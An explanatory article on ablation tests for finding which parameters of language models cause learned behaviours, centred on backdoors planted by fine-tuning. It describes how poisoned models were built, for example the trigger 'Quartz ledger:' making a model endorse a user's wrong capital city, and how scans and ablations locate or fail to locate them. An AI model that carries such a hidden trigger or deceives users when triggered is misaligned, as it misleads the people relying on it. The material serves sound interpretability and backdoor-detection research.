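# Ablation tests of which parameters cause backdoors and other learned behaviours

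## What does it mean to test a parameter by disabling it?

In an ablation test, researchers disable part of a trained neural network, run it again on the same inputs, and check whether a particular behaviour disappears. They use the test to find out which of the network's parameters, the numbers set by training, cause the behaviour and which merely vary along with it. One use is studying backdoors, which are behaviours that someone has trained into a model and that appear only when the input contains a particular pattern.

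Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, built small language models with backdoors of this kind. One started from SmolLM2-360M, an open model with about 360 million parameters, and learned to name the correct capital city even when the user suggests a wrong one. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and adds that it might be Quito, the model should still answer Lima. Khilar put the phrase "Quartz ledger:" in front of one in eight training questions and changed the target answers to those questions to agree with the user. The finished model answers Lima to the Peru question unless the phrase comes first, in which case it answers Quito.

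The phrase is the trigger, and agreeing with a wrong answer is the payload, the behaviour that the trigger switches on. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of inputs with the trigger on which the payload appears, and clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without it. Khilar's models with working backdoors have an ASR near 1.00 and a clean accuracy of about 0.88, the same as before the poisoning, so ordinary use would not expose the backdoors.

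### What a scan of the weights leaves open

Khilar aimed to find the trigger without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the weights of a trusted reference, a clean model trained from the same original without poisoned examples, from the suspect model's weights. It then measures how strongly the difference acts on each of the 49,152 tokens (words and pieces of words) in the vocabulary. The raw scores are nearly useless, because even two unrelated clean models trained from the same original give token rankings that correlate at +0.78. When Khilar compares each token's score with its usual score in clean models, "ledger" ranks first.

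The scan has marked some weights as unusual in the expected way, but it would look the same whether or not those weights produce the backdoor. They might detect the phrase and pass on a signal that leads to the wrong answer. Other weights might already have been doing this early in training, with the marked ones adapting to the result afterwards and nothing depending on them. Or the same training examples might have changed both groups side by side, since gradient descent, the standard training procedure, slightly changes nearly every trainable weight at each step.

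Khilar checked by setting every scanned weight back to its original value, and the ASR stayed at 0.97. The opposite mismatch occurred in one model, where further training had destroyed the backdoor but the scan still ranked a piece of the trigger first. Scans can still be useful for detection. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) reports perfect separation of poisoned from harmless adapters (small sets of add-on weights) on held-out benchmarks for three model families, also without running the models. Even a detector that accurate may not show which weights cause the backdoor. Khilar's models are small and share one synthetic task, so the results prove that weights can carry a trace of a backdoor without causing it, but give little idea of how often this happens.

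### The parts that a test can disable

Parameters, or weights, are the numbers in a network that are set during training and stay the same from one input to the next. Activations are the numbers the network computes from a particular input on its way to an output. A neuron is a unit that produces one activation, usually by taking a weighted sum of its inputs and applying a simple nonlinear function.

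Most language models are transformers, which alternate two kinds of layer. An attention layer has several attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer is a block of neurons that processes each token position separately. Both kinds of layer read from the residual stream, a vector the model keeps for each token, and add their results to it. Khilar's backdoors came from fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a narrower set of examples and changes its parameters slightly.

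A component is any part of the model that an experimenter can disable, from a single weight to a whole layer. It can also be a direction in the residual stream or a low-rank piece of a weight matrix, which acts along only one or a few directions. The candidate is the component or set of components suspected of causing the behaviour. Ablation means disabling the candidate by replacing its weights or output with a reference value, such as zero or an average. Khilar's check used the values from before fine-tuning, a method called reset to base.

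### The comparison in symbols

Write θ for all the parameters of the model, x for an input, and B(θ, x) for the behaviour on that input. In the example, B is 1 if the model gives the user's wrong answer and 0 otherwise. Write θ∖C for the same model with the candidate C disabled and everything else left alone. The effect of the candidate on one input is

δ(x) = B(θ, x) − B(θ∖C, x)

and the test reports its average, once over triggered inputs and once over untriggered ones. With B defined as above, the average over triggered inputs is just the fall in ASR. On untriggered inputs the payload hardly ever appears in the first place, so the experimenter needs a second B there, usually clean accuracy.

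Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, make the same comparison in the opposite order, subtracting the intact model's performance from the ablated model's. They require that the two models differ only in the value of the ablated component, because otherwise the difference would also include the effects of other changes.

The whole procedure is called counterfactual ablation because it tests what the model would have done without the candidate. (Li and Janson use that name only for a narrower technique, replacing a component's output with its output on a matched input that lacks the feature of interest. "Paired-input ablation" is a less confusing term for that technique.) Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces the underlying idea of cause to Hume and the philosopher David Lewis. For Lewis, one event depends causally on another if it would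 happen with the other and would not happen without it.

In most sciences, researchers can't observe the same subject both with and without an intervention. A patient either took the drug or didn't, so they compare groups instead. A network can be run both ways on the same input. Asiaee (2026) notes in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* that there is no extra randomness inside the network, so a fixed input and a fixed intervention determine the output. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) treats the network's own graph of computations as its causal graph, in which an intervention cuts a component off from its usual inputs, gives it a new value, and lets everything downstream run as before. Text generation often involves chance because the software samples each next token, but the experimenter can fix the random seed or compare probabilities.

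Keeping the two runs otherwise identical takes some care. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) describes an ablation in multi-turn conversations, where both runs use the same code and differ only in whether the intervention is on. The ablation still changed some first-turn answers, before the behaviour of interest could arise, so the comparison uses only questions that the model answered correctly in both runs.

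Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that ordinary ablation does not by itself support counterfactual claims. They sort causal questions using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder. Its bottom rung is association (do these activations go along with refusals?), the middle is intervention (does changing them change the refusal rate on average?), and the top is the counterfactual (would this particular prompt have been refused if the activations had been different?). They place ordinary ablation on the middle rung because the top one requires a model of what stays fixed. They also annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that roughly half can be read as stronger than the evidence supports.

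This objection seems too strict when the claim is only about a particular set of weights and a recorded prompt. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) describes counterfactual reasoning for a simple network in three steps: infer the outside conditions, change the chosen variable, and propagate the change. Here the only outside condition is the input, which the experimenter already has, and the network itself is the causal model. Joshi and colleagues' objection is stronger when a paper goes from "disabling these weights stopped the payload on these prompts" to "these are the model's agreement weights", because the second claim covers prompts that nobody ran and assigns the weights a meaning.

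Even the modest claim depends on how the test was run. Asiaee proposes writing every reported effect as an average over a stated distribution of inputs and a stated distribution of interventions, since changing either one changes the claim. A test on triggered questions about capitals is no evidence about triggered requests for computer code. The reference value also matters, because an unnatural replacement can itself disrupt later layers. The choice of measure matters as well. If the model always outputs its most likely answer, an ablation may cut the probability of the payload from 0.99 to 0.60 and leave the ASR at 1.00. Sampling error adds further uncertainty. By Hoeffding's inequality, the simplest bound that Asiaee uses, a rate from 96 independent prompts (the number in each of Khilar's test sets) has a margin of error of about 0.14 either way at 95% confidence.

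### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

Khilar also tried a different ablation, which removes the response of layers 0 to 5 to a single direction, that of the token at the top of the scan. The results for three models with the trigger "Deployment mode:" were as follows.

| | Candidate intact | Candidate disabled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger present | ASR 1.00 | ASR 0.00 |
| Trigger absent | Clean accuracy 0.88 | Clean accuracy 0.88 |

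The left column shows that the model has a backdoor. The top row tests necessity, which means that disabling only the candidate makes the behaviour fail. The bottom row helps test specificity, which means that disabling the candidate harms the target behaviour much more than other behaviours. The top row alone would be weak evidence, because disabling an entire layer might also bring the ASR to zero by leaving the model unable to answer anything.

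The results are not always so clear. Across all 17 models that Khilar edited in this way, mean ASR fell to 0.14 and mean clean accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.82. Removing the direction of a random token also lowered mean ASR, to 0.65, so part of the fall may come from any edit of this type. Khilar also subtracted from the weights a general tendency to agree with users. This edit had a strong effect but poor specificity, lowering ASR to 0.03 and clean accuracy to 0.67.

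Resetting every scanned weight to base had left the backdoor almost untouched. The results probably differ because the two ablations disable different things. A reset undoes only what fine-tuning did to those matrices. Removing the token's direction appears to also remove the original model's response to the word, so the trigger barely affects the early layers. Deleting the token from the prompt works about as well as the edit, with a mean ASR of 0.05 against 0.10 over six trigger designs. If this explanation is right, the edit shows that the backdoor depends on the model's ability to process the word "mode", which is a much weaker finding than that the fine-tuned changes in those layers implement the backdoor.

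A component can also be only partly necessary for a behaviour. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) removed one direction from the residual stream of an 80-layer model. The behaviour, which the paper calls "derailing", fell from 21 of 50 test items to 9, and from 23 to 5 when the two halves of the data were swapped. Removing a random direction changed the wording of most answers but left the behaviour in place, so the fall can't be explained by disturbance to the model alone. On the remaining items, something other than the removed direction still produced the behaviour.

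Nothing in the table shows whether the candidate is sufficient for the behaviour. Showing that requires a further run in which activating or restoring the candidate produces the behaviour in a stated setting where it was absent. *LLM Forensics* (2026) tests both necessity and sufficiency on language models whose trigger makes them switch to another language. It uses a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites an activation as a sum of learned features. To test necessity, it switches off suspected features on triggered prompts. To test sufficiency, it adds a feature to ordinary English prompts, and if the model then changes language, the paper calls that feature a "sufficient handle". Rewriting the activation can damage the backdoor even when no feature is removed, so the paper reports an ablation only where the model with rewritten activations still switches language at least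 half the time.

Neither result implies the other. Joshi and colleagues point out that several components may each be able to produce a behaviour, in which case the behaviour survives the loss of any one of them. Conversely, the matrix that turns a language model's last activations into words is necessary for every answer the model gives, including backdoored ones, but that doesn't make it the backdoor.

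For that reason, specificity should be measured separately. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) requires that disabling the suspected features change the model's preferences on sentences that break a rule of grammar, leave well-formed sentences nearly unchanged, and have a larger effect than disabling a random set of the same size. Components of a real backdoor can fail this kind of test. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) disabled attention heads that matter both for a trigger that switches the output to German and for ordinary German. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, rose on both kinds of prompt, so these heads contribute to the backdoor but aren't specific to it.

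### Disabling weights and replacing activations

*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) distinguishes work that intervenes on activations from work that intervenes on parameters. An edited weight stays edited for every input and at every token position. Ordinary questions therefore pass through the altered matrix too, which is why the table needs its bottom row. An activation exists only during a particular run, so the experimenter can choose to replace it only on triggered prompts, or only at the position of the word "ledger".

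Setting all of a neuron's outgoing weights to zero has the same effect as setting its activation to zero on every input. Experimenters can also switch weights off for one input at a time. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits a model's weights into components and masks them separately for each data point. It requires that removing any combination of the unimportant components leaves the output unchanged. A permanent edit to a model that people use can't vary by input in this way.

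Activation experiments give indirect evidence about which parameters cause a behaviour. Suppose that replacing the residual stream after layer 10 on triggered prompts stops the payload. The signal evidently passes through that point, but the weights that produced it could be in layer 10 or any layer before it.

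## What should a disabled component be replaced with?

Whether an ablation removes a behaviour can depend entirely on the value that the experimenter puts in the component's place. A network with a single output unit is enough to show this. Its output is

ReLU(n + t − 5.5)

where ReLU is a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. The neuron n is 5 on every input. The neuron t is 1 if the input contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. The output is therefore 0.5 with the trigger and 0 without it. If any output above zero counts as the payload, this network has a backdoor.

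Setting n to zero gives ReLU(1 − 5.5) = 0 on triggered inputs, so the backdoor disappears. Replacing n with its average over many inputs, or with its value on another input, leaves it at 5, so the backdoor works as well as before.

### In what sense is n a cause?

Both results are correct, because the two ablations test different things. Setting n to zero tests whether the payload would still appear if n contributed nothing. It wouldn't, so n counts as a cause in Lewis's sense. Replacing n with its average tests whether the payload depends on information that n carries about the input. n carries none, because its value is the same on every input.

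The payload requires both n and t, but t explains why it appears on some inputs and not on others, just as a fire needs both oxygen and a spark, but the spark explains why it started when it did. Studying t is therefore more useful for understanding how the network recognises the trigger. Disabling either neuron would stop the payload, although setting n to zero may also break other behaviours that rely on it.

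Setting t to zero removes the backdoor, but the effect of replacing t with its average depends on the prompts used to compute it. If a share p of the prompts contain the trigger, the average is p, and the output becomes ReLU(p − 0.5) on every input. With triggers in half of the prompts, the output is 0 and the backdoor disappears. With triggers in 90% of them, the output is 0.4, so the payload appears even on inputs without the trigger. If all the prompts contain the trigger, the average is 1 and the ablation has no effect on them. The average for a backdoor test should therefore come mainly from prompts without the trigger.

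Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, guard against a similar problem when they look for the attention heads that classify the sentiment of Indonesian text. They average each head's output over equal numbers of examples from each class, so that the reference value doesn't favour one answer.

### The main operations

The table gives the replacement each common form of ablation uses and the question it answers. a(x) is the component's output on input x, W is a weight matrix, and v is a direction of length one. Averages and random draws come from a set of prompts the experimenter chooses.

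| Operation | Replacement | Question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero ablation | 0 | What if the component contributed nothing? |
| Mean ablation | the average of a(X) over prompts X | What if its output were the same typical value on every input? |
| Resample ablation | a(x′), for a random prompt x′ | What if its output came from an unrelated input? |
| Paired-input ablation | a(π(x)), where π(x) is a matched input without the feature | What if its output were the one it gives when the feature is absent? |
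| Optimal ablation | the constant a* that best preserves the model's outputs | How well could the model do with no information from this component? |
| Projecting out a direction | a(x) − (v·a(x))v | What if the output had no part along v? |
| Zeroing weights | W → 0 | What if these connections didn't exist? |
| Reset to base | W → W before fine-tuning | What if fine-tuning had left these weights alone? |

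In zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation, the replacement doesn't depend on the current input. Li and Janson call these methods total ablation, because no information about the input can pass through the component. Paired-input ablation is only partial, because the matched input shares most of its text with the original and the replacement still carries the information they have in common.

For one of Khilar's backdoored models, a question that begins "Quartz ledger:" could be paired with the same question after a harmless phrase of the same length. If the lengths differ, every later token shifts position, and the experimenter can't easily swap activations token by token. Experimenters have to work out how to build such pairs for each new task, as Li and Janson point out, and for some tasks it may be impossible. Nur'aini and colleagues used averages instead because ordinary prose rarely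 has an obvious neutral counterpart.

Projecting out a direction also requires a choice between zero and the mean. The formula in the table sets the part of the activation along v to zero. Li and Janson instead set it to its average, by subtracting the average activation μ, removing the part along v, and adding μ back. If that average is far from zero, the two versions can give different results in the same way as the two ablations of n. Experimenters can also build the projection into the weights by replacing a matrix W that is applied to the activation with W(I − vvᵀ), where I is the identity matrix. The part of the activation along v then has no effect on the matrix's output for any input.

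Zeroing the weights going into a neuron doesn't always make its output zero, because the neuron still computes a constant from its bias, a trained number added to the weighted sum. Li and Janson describe a similar case in some methods for pruning (deleting parts of a network to make it smaller). These methods multiply a block's output by a factor and add a constant. When the factor reaches zero, the block outputs only the constant, whatever the input, and training has tuned that constant to suit the pruned model. If the constant were the 5 that n supplies, the backdoor would survive.

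An experimenter can also blend the original value with the replacement, and some methods learn how much of each to use.

### Values that later layers have never received

Training prepares later layers only for the values that earlier layers produce. Suppose the small network also contains a unit that computes ReLU(4 − n). Because n is always 5, this unit outputs 0 throughout training, so later layers are never trained to handle any other value from it. Setting n to zero makes the unit output 4. If a behaviour elsewhere in the network then fails, the cause could be the loss of the 5 or the later layers' response to a 4 they never received in training.

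Li and Janson distinguish between deletion, which removes the information the component carried about the input, and spoofing, in which the replacement value inserts false information. The false information may lead the model to treat the input as a different one, or it may conflict with the model's other activations and produce a state that never arose in training.

The operations differ in how much spoofing they risk. Zero has no special meaning for most components and may be far from any value they normally take. The mean is usually closer, but it can also be a value that never occurs, like 0.5 for t. Resampling always supplies a value that the component does produce, but that value may not match the rest of the model's activations. If one head's output comes from a question about France while the rest of the model is processing a question about Peru, later layers receive a combination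 that no prompt would create. Paired inputs make such mismatches less likely because most of their text is the same. Projecting out a direction limits the disturbance by leaving the rest of the activation unchanged, but zero may still be an unusual value along v. Resetting a component to base makes it work as it did in the base model, but fine-tuning has adjusted the surrounding layers to a different output.

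No replacement method entirely avoids putting the network in unfamiliar states. Li and Janson point out that a neuron's value can usually be recovered almost exactly from the other neurons in its layer, so changing that neuron alone nearly always creates a new combination of values. They argue that this is harmless as long as the replacement has the same effect on later layers as the original value.

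Developers could train the model with dropout, which sets random components to zero, so that later layers regularly receive zeros and learn to treat them as missing information. But retraining produces a different model from the one under study. Dropout also encourages redundancy by spreading each computation over more components, which makes the computation harder to locate.

### Optimal ablation

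Li and Janson's own method searches for the constant that does the least damage. Write M(x) for the intact model's output and M_a(x) for its output when the component is fixed at the value a. The optimal constant is

a* = argmin over a of g(a), where g(a) = E[L(M_a(X), M(X))]

L measures how far apart two outputs are, and E is the average over the chosen prompts. Li and Janson approximate a* by gradient descent, starting from the component's mean.

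By definition, a* is the constant with the lowest average loss, g(a*), so zero and mean ablation can't give a lower loss. Resample ablation can't either, because its expected loss is an average of g(a) over many values of a, and an average is never below the minimum. Li and Janson therefore attribute any loss above g(a*) to spoofing.

One comparison of these methods used GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, and sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the correct next word is "John". For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of that under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. Optimal ablation also ranked the components in nearly the same order as paired-input ablation, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.590 for zero ablation.

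These figures suggest that zero ablation greatly overstates how much information most components carry about the input. Whether the remaining 89% is an error depends on what the test is meant to find. In the small network, the optimal constant for n is 5, so Li and Janson's analysis would count the whole effect of setting n to zero as spoofing. That is right if the aim is to find which components carry information about the trigger, but the payload still needs something to supply the 5.

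Li and Janson acknowledge other limits of optimal ablation. A component that normally carries precise information may have no neutral value, so some spoofing can remain. The search may also find a constant that activates a mechanism the model didn't previously use for the task. They think this is unlikely for complex tasks, because keeping unused mechanisms would waste the model's capacity.

Backdoors add a further complication, because the search favours constants that preserve the model's outputs, including the payload. Suppose that half of the inputs to the small network contain the trigger and that L is squared error. The best constant for t is then 0.75, which gives an output of 0.25 on every input. The trigger no longer makes any difference, but by the earlier definition the payload now appears on every input. An experimenter who looked only at triggered inputs would conclude that the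 backdoor had survived, so the comparison has to include untriggered inputs too.

### When the choice changes the conclusion

Much of the evidence on this question comes from research on circuits. A circuit is a small set of a model's components and connections that researchers hypothesize performs some task. They usually test this by ablating everything else and checking whether the model can still do the task.

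*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) studies a tiny transformer whose weights were compiled from a program rather than trained, so its algorithm is known. At each position in a text, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One connection runs from the input to an attention head in the second layer, and the model uses it only to get the position of each token. Positions are the same for every input, so resampling leaves this information intact and the correct circuit doesn't need the connection. Zero ablation destroys the information, so under that method the correct circuit must include the connection.

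An earlier benchmark tested three circuit-finding algorithms that used or approximated resampling, but it counted the connection as part of the correct circuit. All three appeared to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues adjusted two of the algorithms to work on individual connections and scored all three against the circuit that is correct under resampling. All three recovered that circuit perfectly.

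The same group found that results for GPT-2's circuit for completing sentences with the right name varied widely with the ablation method. The researchers who discovered this circuit had replaced everything outside it with mean values, and reported that it kept 87% of the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong names. Resampling gave systematically lower figures than mean ablation, and some combinations of methods gave results above 100% or below 0%. Including more prompts in the average also gave higher scores. Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. They recommend zero ablation for a circuit that includes whatever makes the model output a name at all, and mean ablation for one that only chooses between names.

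Li and Janson's results for the same circuit support this. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of equal size they found had a loss only 29% lower than the hand-found circuit's. Under the other operations, circuits smaller than the hand-found one had losses 84% to 85% lower. The hand-found circuit therefore looks close to the best possible under optimal ablation but poor under the other operations.

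*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the choice of ablation operation affects whether parts of a model look specialised. The researchers studied how models copy a token that appeared earlier in a sequence, and varied how common the tokens were in ordinary text. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The circuits for rare and common tokens contained partly different connections, as if the model had separate mechanisms for each.

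To test this, Makou and colleagues took the connections that appeared in the circuit for only one frequency band, added them to a core that all the circuits shared, and measured accuracy on every band. Under resampling, the connections improved accuracy on their own band by 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points more than on the others, a small but statistically significant advantage in all five models. Under zero ablation, the advantage was at most 1.2 points and changed sign in two models. They conclude that the advantage was probably a product of resampling. One possible reason is that each circuit became slightly adapted to the replacement values, which came from random tokens in the same band.

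This evidence is weaker than it first appears. Under zero ablation, accuracy in the three largest models fell below 0.4%, which left almost no room for the added connections to show an advantage on their own band. The 160-million-parameter model is more informative, because the added connections still raised its accuracy by 12.7 points both on their own band and on the others. Mean ablation gave no statistically significant advantage in any model, but the estimated advantages in the three largest were about 5 to 7 points, larger than under resampling. The broader claim that all the bands share one mechanism has other support. For example, in all five models, swapping activations between bands transferred the answer almost exactly as often as swapping them within a band.

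Makou and colleagues are more cautious about a second task, choosing between "is" and "are". One model showed an advantage of 1.9 points under resampling and 0.2 under zero ablation. The difference between these two figures wasn't significant, so they don't claim that resampling created the advantage. An effect can be significant under one operation and not under another even if its true size is the same under both.

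In other studies, the choice of replacement made little difference. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) used zero ablation on circuits for six tasks in five language models. Disabling a task's own circuit of heads and MLP blocks reduced accuracy about as much as disabling another task's circuit, while circuits made up of individual neurons were more specific to their tasks. These conclusions held when the experiments were repeated with mean ablation. Nur'aini and colleagues also tested their selected heads with both methods. In a model with 3 billion parameters, mean ablation of these heads cut accuracy on Indonesian text by 54%, compared with 4% for random heads outside the circuit. Zero ablation gave more variable results in some tests, but disabling the selected heads still caused the largest average fall.

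If a payload disappears under zero ablation but survives both mean and resample ablation, the component may be supplying a constant that the payload needs, or zeroing the component may be disturbing later layers. Trying several constants would help separate these explanations, since a disturbance is more likely if the payload fails only near zero.

### The base model as a reference

Reset to base seems well suited to backdoors that come from fine-tuning, because it returns weights to their values from before the backdoor existed. But the base model also lacks everything else that fine-tuning taught. In Khilar's example, the same fine-tuning taught the backdoor, the answer format and the resistance to wrong suggestions. If a reset removed the ability to answer such questions, the ASR would fall even if the reset weights had nothing to do with the trigger.

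The opposite error is also possible. If the original model tends to accept users' suggestions, a reset could remove the training against that tendency along with the backdoor. The model would then agree with wrong answers with or without the trigger, so the ASR would stay high. A drop in clean accuracy would reveal either problem.

A better replacement might be the corresponding weights from a clean twin, like the unpoisoned model that Khilar's scan uses for comparison. This should preserve more of the model's performance on the ordinary task. However, few people investigating a suspicious model will have a clean twin. Two training runs also differ in ways unrelated to the backdoor, so any comparison between a clean model and a poisoned one mixes the mechanism that responds to the trigger with other effects of training.

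Comparing two inputs within one model avoids this problem. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* does this with Gaperon, a family of language models with 1 to 24 billion parameters. A sequence of three Latin words makes these models switch from English to French or German. For each language, the researchers built ten fake triggers with the same total length and number of tokens per word as the real one. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies the French trigger in the 8-billion-parameter model and compares it with the same nine tokens in random order. The researchers can then copy each attention head's contribution from one run to the other. Gaperon's developers planted the triggers during pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, so resetting components to their values before fine-tuning wouldn't remove the triggers.

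Within-model comparisons can still miss part of what training did. Suppose fine-tuning raised n from 4 to 5 and left t unchanged. The original model had no backdoor, because ReLU(4 + 1 − 5.5) = 0, so the change to n created it. A paired-input ablation of n would have no effect, since n is 5 with or without the trigger. Resetting n to 4 would remove the backdoor and identify the weight responsible.

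## If the behaviour disappears, was the component responsible?

If the payload stops appearing when an experimenter disables a candidate, the candidate may have produced it. But the ablation could also have damaged the model so badly that it can't answer anything, or disabling any other component of the same size might have had the same effect. The editing code could contain a mistake. The experimenter might have picked the candidate because it happened to do well on the test prompts. Or the candidate might only pass on a signal that other weights create. The experimenter can check each of these explanations by running the model again.

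### A worked example

The numbers in this table are hypothetical. The model has a backdoor that makes it name the wrong capital city. Candidates A and B are different sets of ten attention heads, and each random set contains ten other heads from the same layers as candidate A.

| Heads disabled | ASR | Clean accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Candidate A | 0.10 | 0.88 |
| Matched random sets, on average | 0.93 | 0.885 |
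| Candidate B | 0.08 | 0.35 |

Disabling candidate A lowers the ASR by 0.98 − 0.10 = 0.88. Disabling the random sets lowers it by 0.05 on average, so about that much of the fall would probably have happened whichever heads the experimenter chose. Subtracting it gives a control-adjusted effect of 0.88 − 0.05 = 0.83. Clean accuracy falls by 0.02 with candidate A disabled and by 0.015 with the random sets disabled, so disabling candidate A reduces clean accuracy hardly more than disabling ten random heads.

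Ablating Candidate B lowers the ASR slightly further, but clean accuracy falls by 0.55, so the model may give the wrong city less often only because it now rarely names any city. Reading its answers to triggered questions would help to check this. If the ablation removed only the backdoor, the model should answer them about as accurately as ordinary questions. If the answers are gibberish, the low ASR is weak evidence that Candidate B was responsible for the backdoor. Candidate B might still contain the weights behind the backdoor along with many others, so the next step would be to disable smaller parts of it.

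High accuracy on clean inputs doesn't rule out all damage either. An ablation could leave the model's knowledge of capitals intact but ruin its arithmetic, so the experimenter should also test the model on unrelated tasks.

### Choosing a random control

The average over the random sets can hide important differences. An average ASR of 0.93 could mean that every set left the ASR near 0.93, or that nineteen sets out of twenty left it at 0.98 and one reduced it to zero. In the second case, a random set also removed the backdoor, so candidate A looks much less unusual.

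A simple test is to rank the candidate's effect among those of the B random sets. If the candidate's effect is the largest, the p-value (the probability of ranking that high if the candidate were no different from a random set) is 1/(B + 1). *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on statistics in this field, points out that 20 random sets are therefore enough to get a p-value below 0.05. If one of the 20 has an effect at least as large as the candidate's, the p-value rises to 2/21, or about 0.10.

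Li and Subramani build the random control into their definition of necessity:

necessity = (accuracy with a random set disabled − accuracy with the circuit disabled) / accuracy of the intact model

With ASR in place of accuracy, candidate A scores (0.93 − 0.10)/0.98, or about 0.85. The paper's random sets contain the same number of attention heads and MLP blocks as the circuit, but the definition doesn't require them to come from the same layers. This could matter because most of the paper's circuits lie towards the later layers, and damage to an early layer can affect every layer after it.

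A fair control is harder to find when the candidate is a direction. *From Behavior to Mechanism* reduced "derailing" (asking a clarifying question instead of carrying out the request) in Llama-3.3-70B by ablating a direction, and used a random direction of the same length as a control. With the random direction ablated, the model derailed on 19 of the 50 items in one half of the data and 23 of the 50 in the other, compared with 21 and 23 without any ablation, although the wording of 42 and 44 answers changed.

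Still, this is a fairly weak control. The model's residual stream has 8,192 dimensions, so a random direction accounts for about 1/8,192 of an activation's squared length on average. A direction fitted to the difference between two groups of prompts usually accounts for much more, so removing it changes the activation more, even though both vectors have length one.

Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, used a stricter control alongside random directions. They studied models that accept spoken requests, and measured each model's tendency to refuse by its refusal margin. This compares the model's scores for opening words typical of a refusal, such as "I'm" in "I'm sorry", with its scores for words such as "Sure". In Qwen2.5-Omni, a 7-billion-parameter model, they fitted a direction to the difference between harmful and harmless requests.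 Removing it at layer 16 lowered the margin by 7.10.

Removing random directions changed the margin by at most 0.02. Foo and Lee then fitted directions to the difference between two groups of harmless requests, which should be unrelated to refusal. Removing these changed the margin by 0.47 on average and by 1.89 at most. Removing the refusal direction still had by far the largest effect, but that effect was about 15 times the average for the fitted directions, compared with at least 350 times the effect of any random direction. Foo and Lee call this result ambiguous under the rule they set in advance, and describe the refusal direction as linked to refusal rather than specific to harmfulness.

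### Damage to one task or to every task

Disabling a candidate component can do more harm than disabling random ones simply because the model needs the candidate for everything. Li and Subramani found this for many circuits. They extracted each circuit, a set of attention heads and MLP blocks, from 1,000 examples of a task and tested it on 200 others. For five of the six tasks, all except Boolean logic, disabling the circuit clearly did more harm than disabling a matched random set.

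The specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses from disabling its own circuit, minus the average it loses from disabling one of the other five circuits. For circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks, the gap was 0.7 percentage points with one method of finding circuits and 5.4 with another. For circuits of individual neurons, it was 29.4 and 26.8 points.

The gaps for heads and MLP blocks are small because the circuits share so many components. In Llama-3.2-3B, the six circuits have 17 components in common, 14 of them MLP blocks. The components that weren't shared usually weren't specialised to one task. Addition was an exception. When its circuit was compared with another task's, the components found only in the addition circuit accounted for 95% of addition accuracy, and disabling them reduced accuracy on the other tasks by 25%.

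Neuron circuits are less consistent, however. With the first method, only 3.9% of the neurons in the circuit for a typical example also appeared in the circuit for the whole task. A set of neurons can therefore be important to a task but account for little of what the model does on a particular input.

The same comparison would be useful for backdoors. An experimenter could find the components that matter most for ordinary questions about capitals and disable those instead of the candidate. If the payload disappears just as reliably, the candidate may be a component the model uses to answer questions in general, like the heads the model uses both for ordinary German and for a trigger that switches the output to German.

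*Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* combines several of these checks in a test of six language models on 13 areas of English grammar. Within the same layer, disabling the suspected features must make ungrammatical sentences more likely (effect), change the average log-likelihood of grammatical ones by less than 0.05 (stability), and favour ungrammatical sentences over grammatical ones (preference). The test judges each result against disabling an equal number of random features.

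In every model, at least six of the 13 areas met the effect requirement, and in two models all 13 did. No model had more than six areas that met the stability requirement. Across the six models, only one area, in GPT-2 small, met all three requirements with statistically significant results.

A test of subject-verb agreement shows why the extra requirements matter. In one layer of GPT-2, disabling the suspected features raised the log-likelihood of ungrammatical sentences by 0.26 and of grammatical sentences by 0.23, so the features seem to affect the likelihood of both kinds of sentence. Had the test used only ungrammatical sentences, the features would look like a detector for agreement errors, because disabling random features lowered the log-likelihood of those sentences by 0.02.

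The preference requirement also has a weakness. The paper calculates preference from the likelihoods of the two sentences after the ablation, not from how much each likelihood changed, so the result depends partly on which sentence the model preferred beforehand. For rules about words such as "any" and "ever", the difference in favour of ungrammatical sentences was 3.90 with the suspected features disabled and 3.82 with random ones disabled, so nearly all of it was there already. The failures on stability are therefore better evidence against specialised detectors than the failures on preference are.

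### New inputs and faulty code

Experimenters usually choose a candidate by searching through many components, and some will look important by chance. Qwen3-4B has 1,188 attention heads and MLP blocks. If none of them affected a behaviour and someone tested each at the 5% level, about 59 would appear to matter. A stricter threshold reduces these false positives, as does choosing the candidate on one set of inputs and testing it on another.

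*From Behavior to Mechanism* fitted one direction on each half of the items and tested it on the other half. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.82, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The paper compared the runs with McNemar's test, which counts only the items whose outcome changed. In one half, the ablation stopped the derailing on 14 items and started it on 2. A split this uneven would arise by chance about 0.4% of the time. In the other half, the ablation stopped the derailing on 18 items and started it on none.

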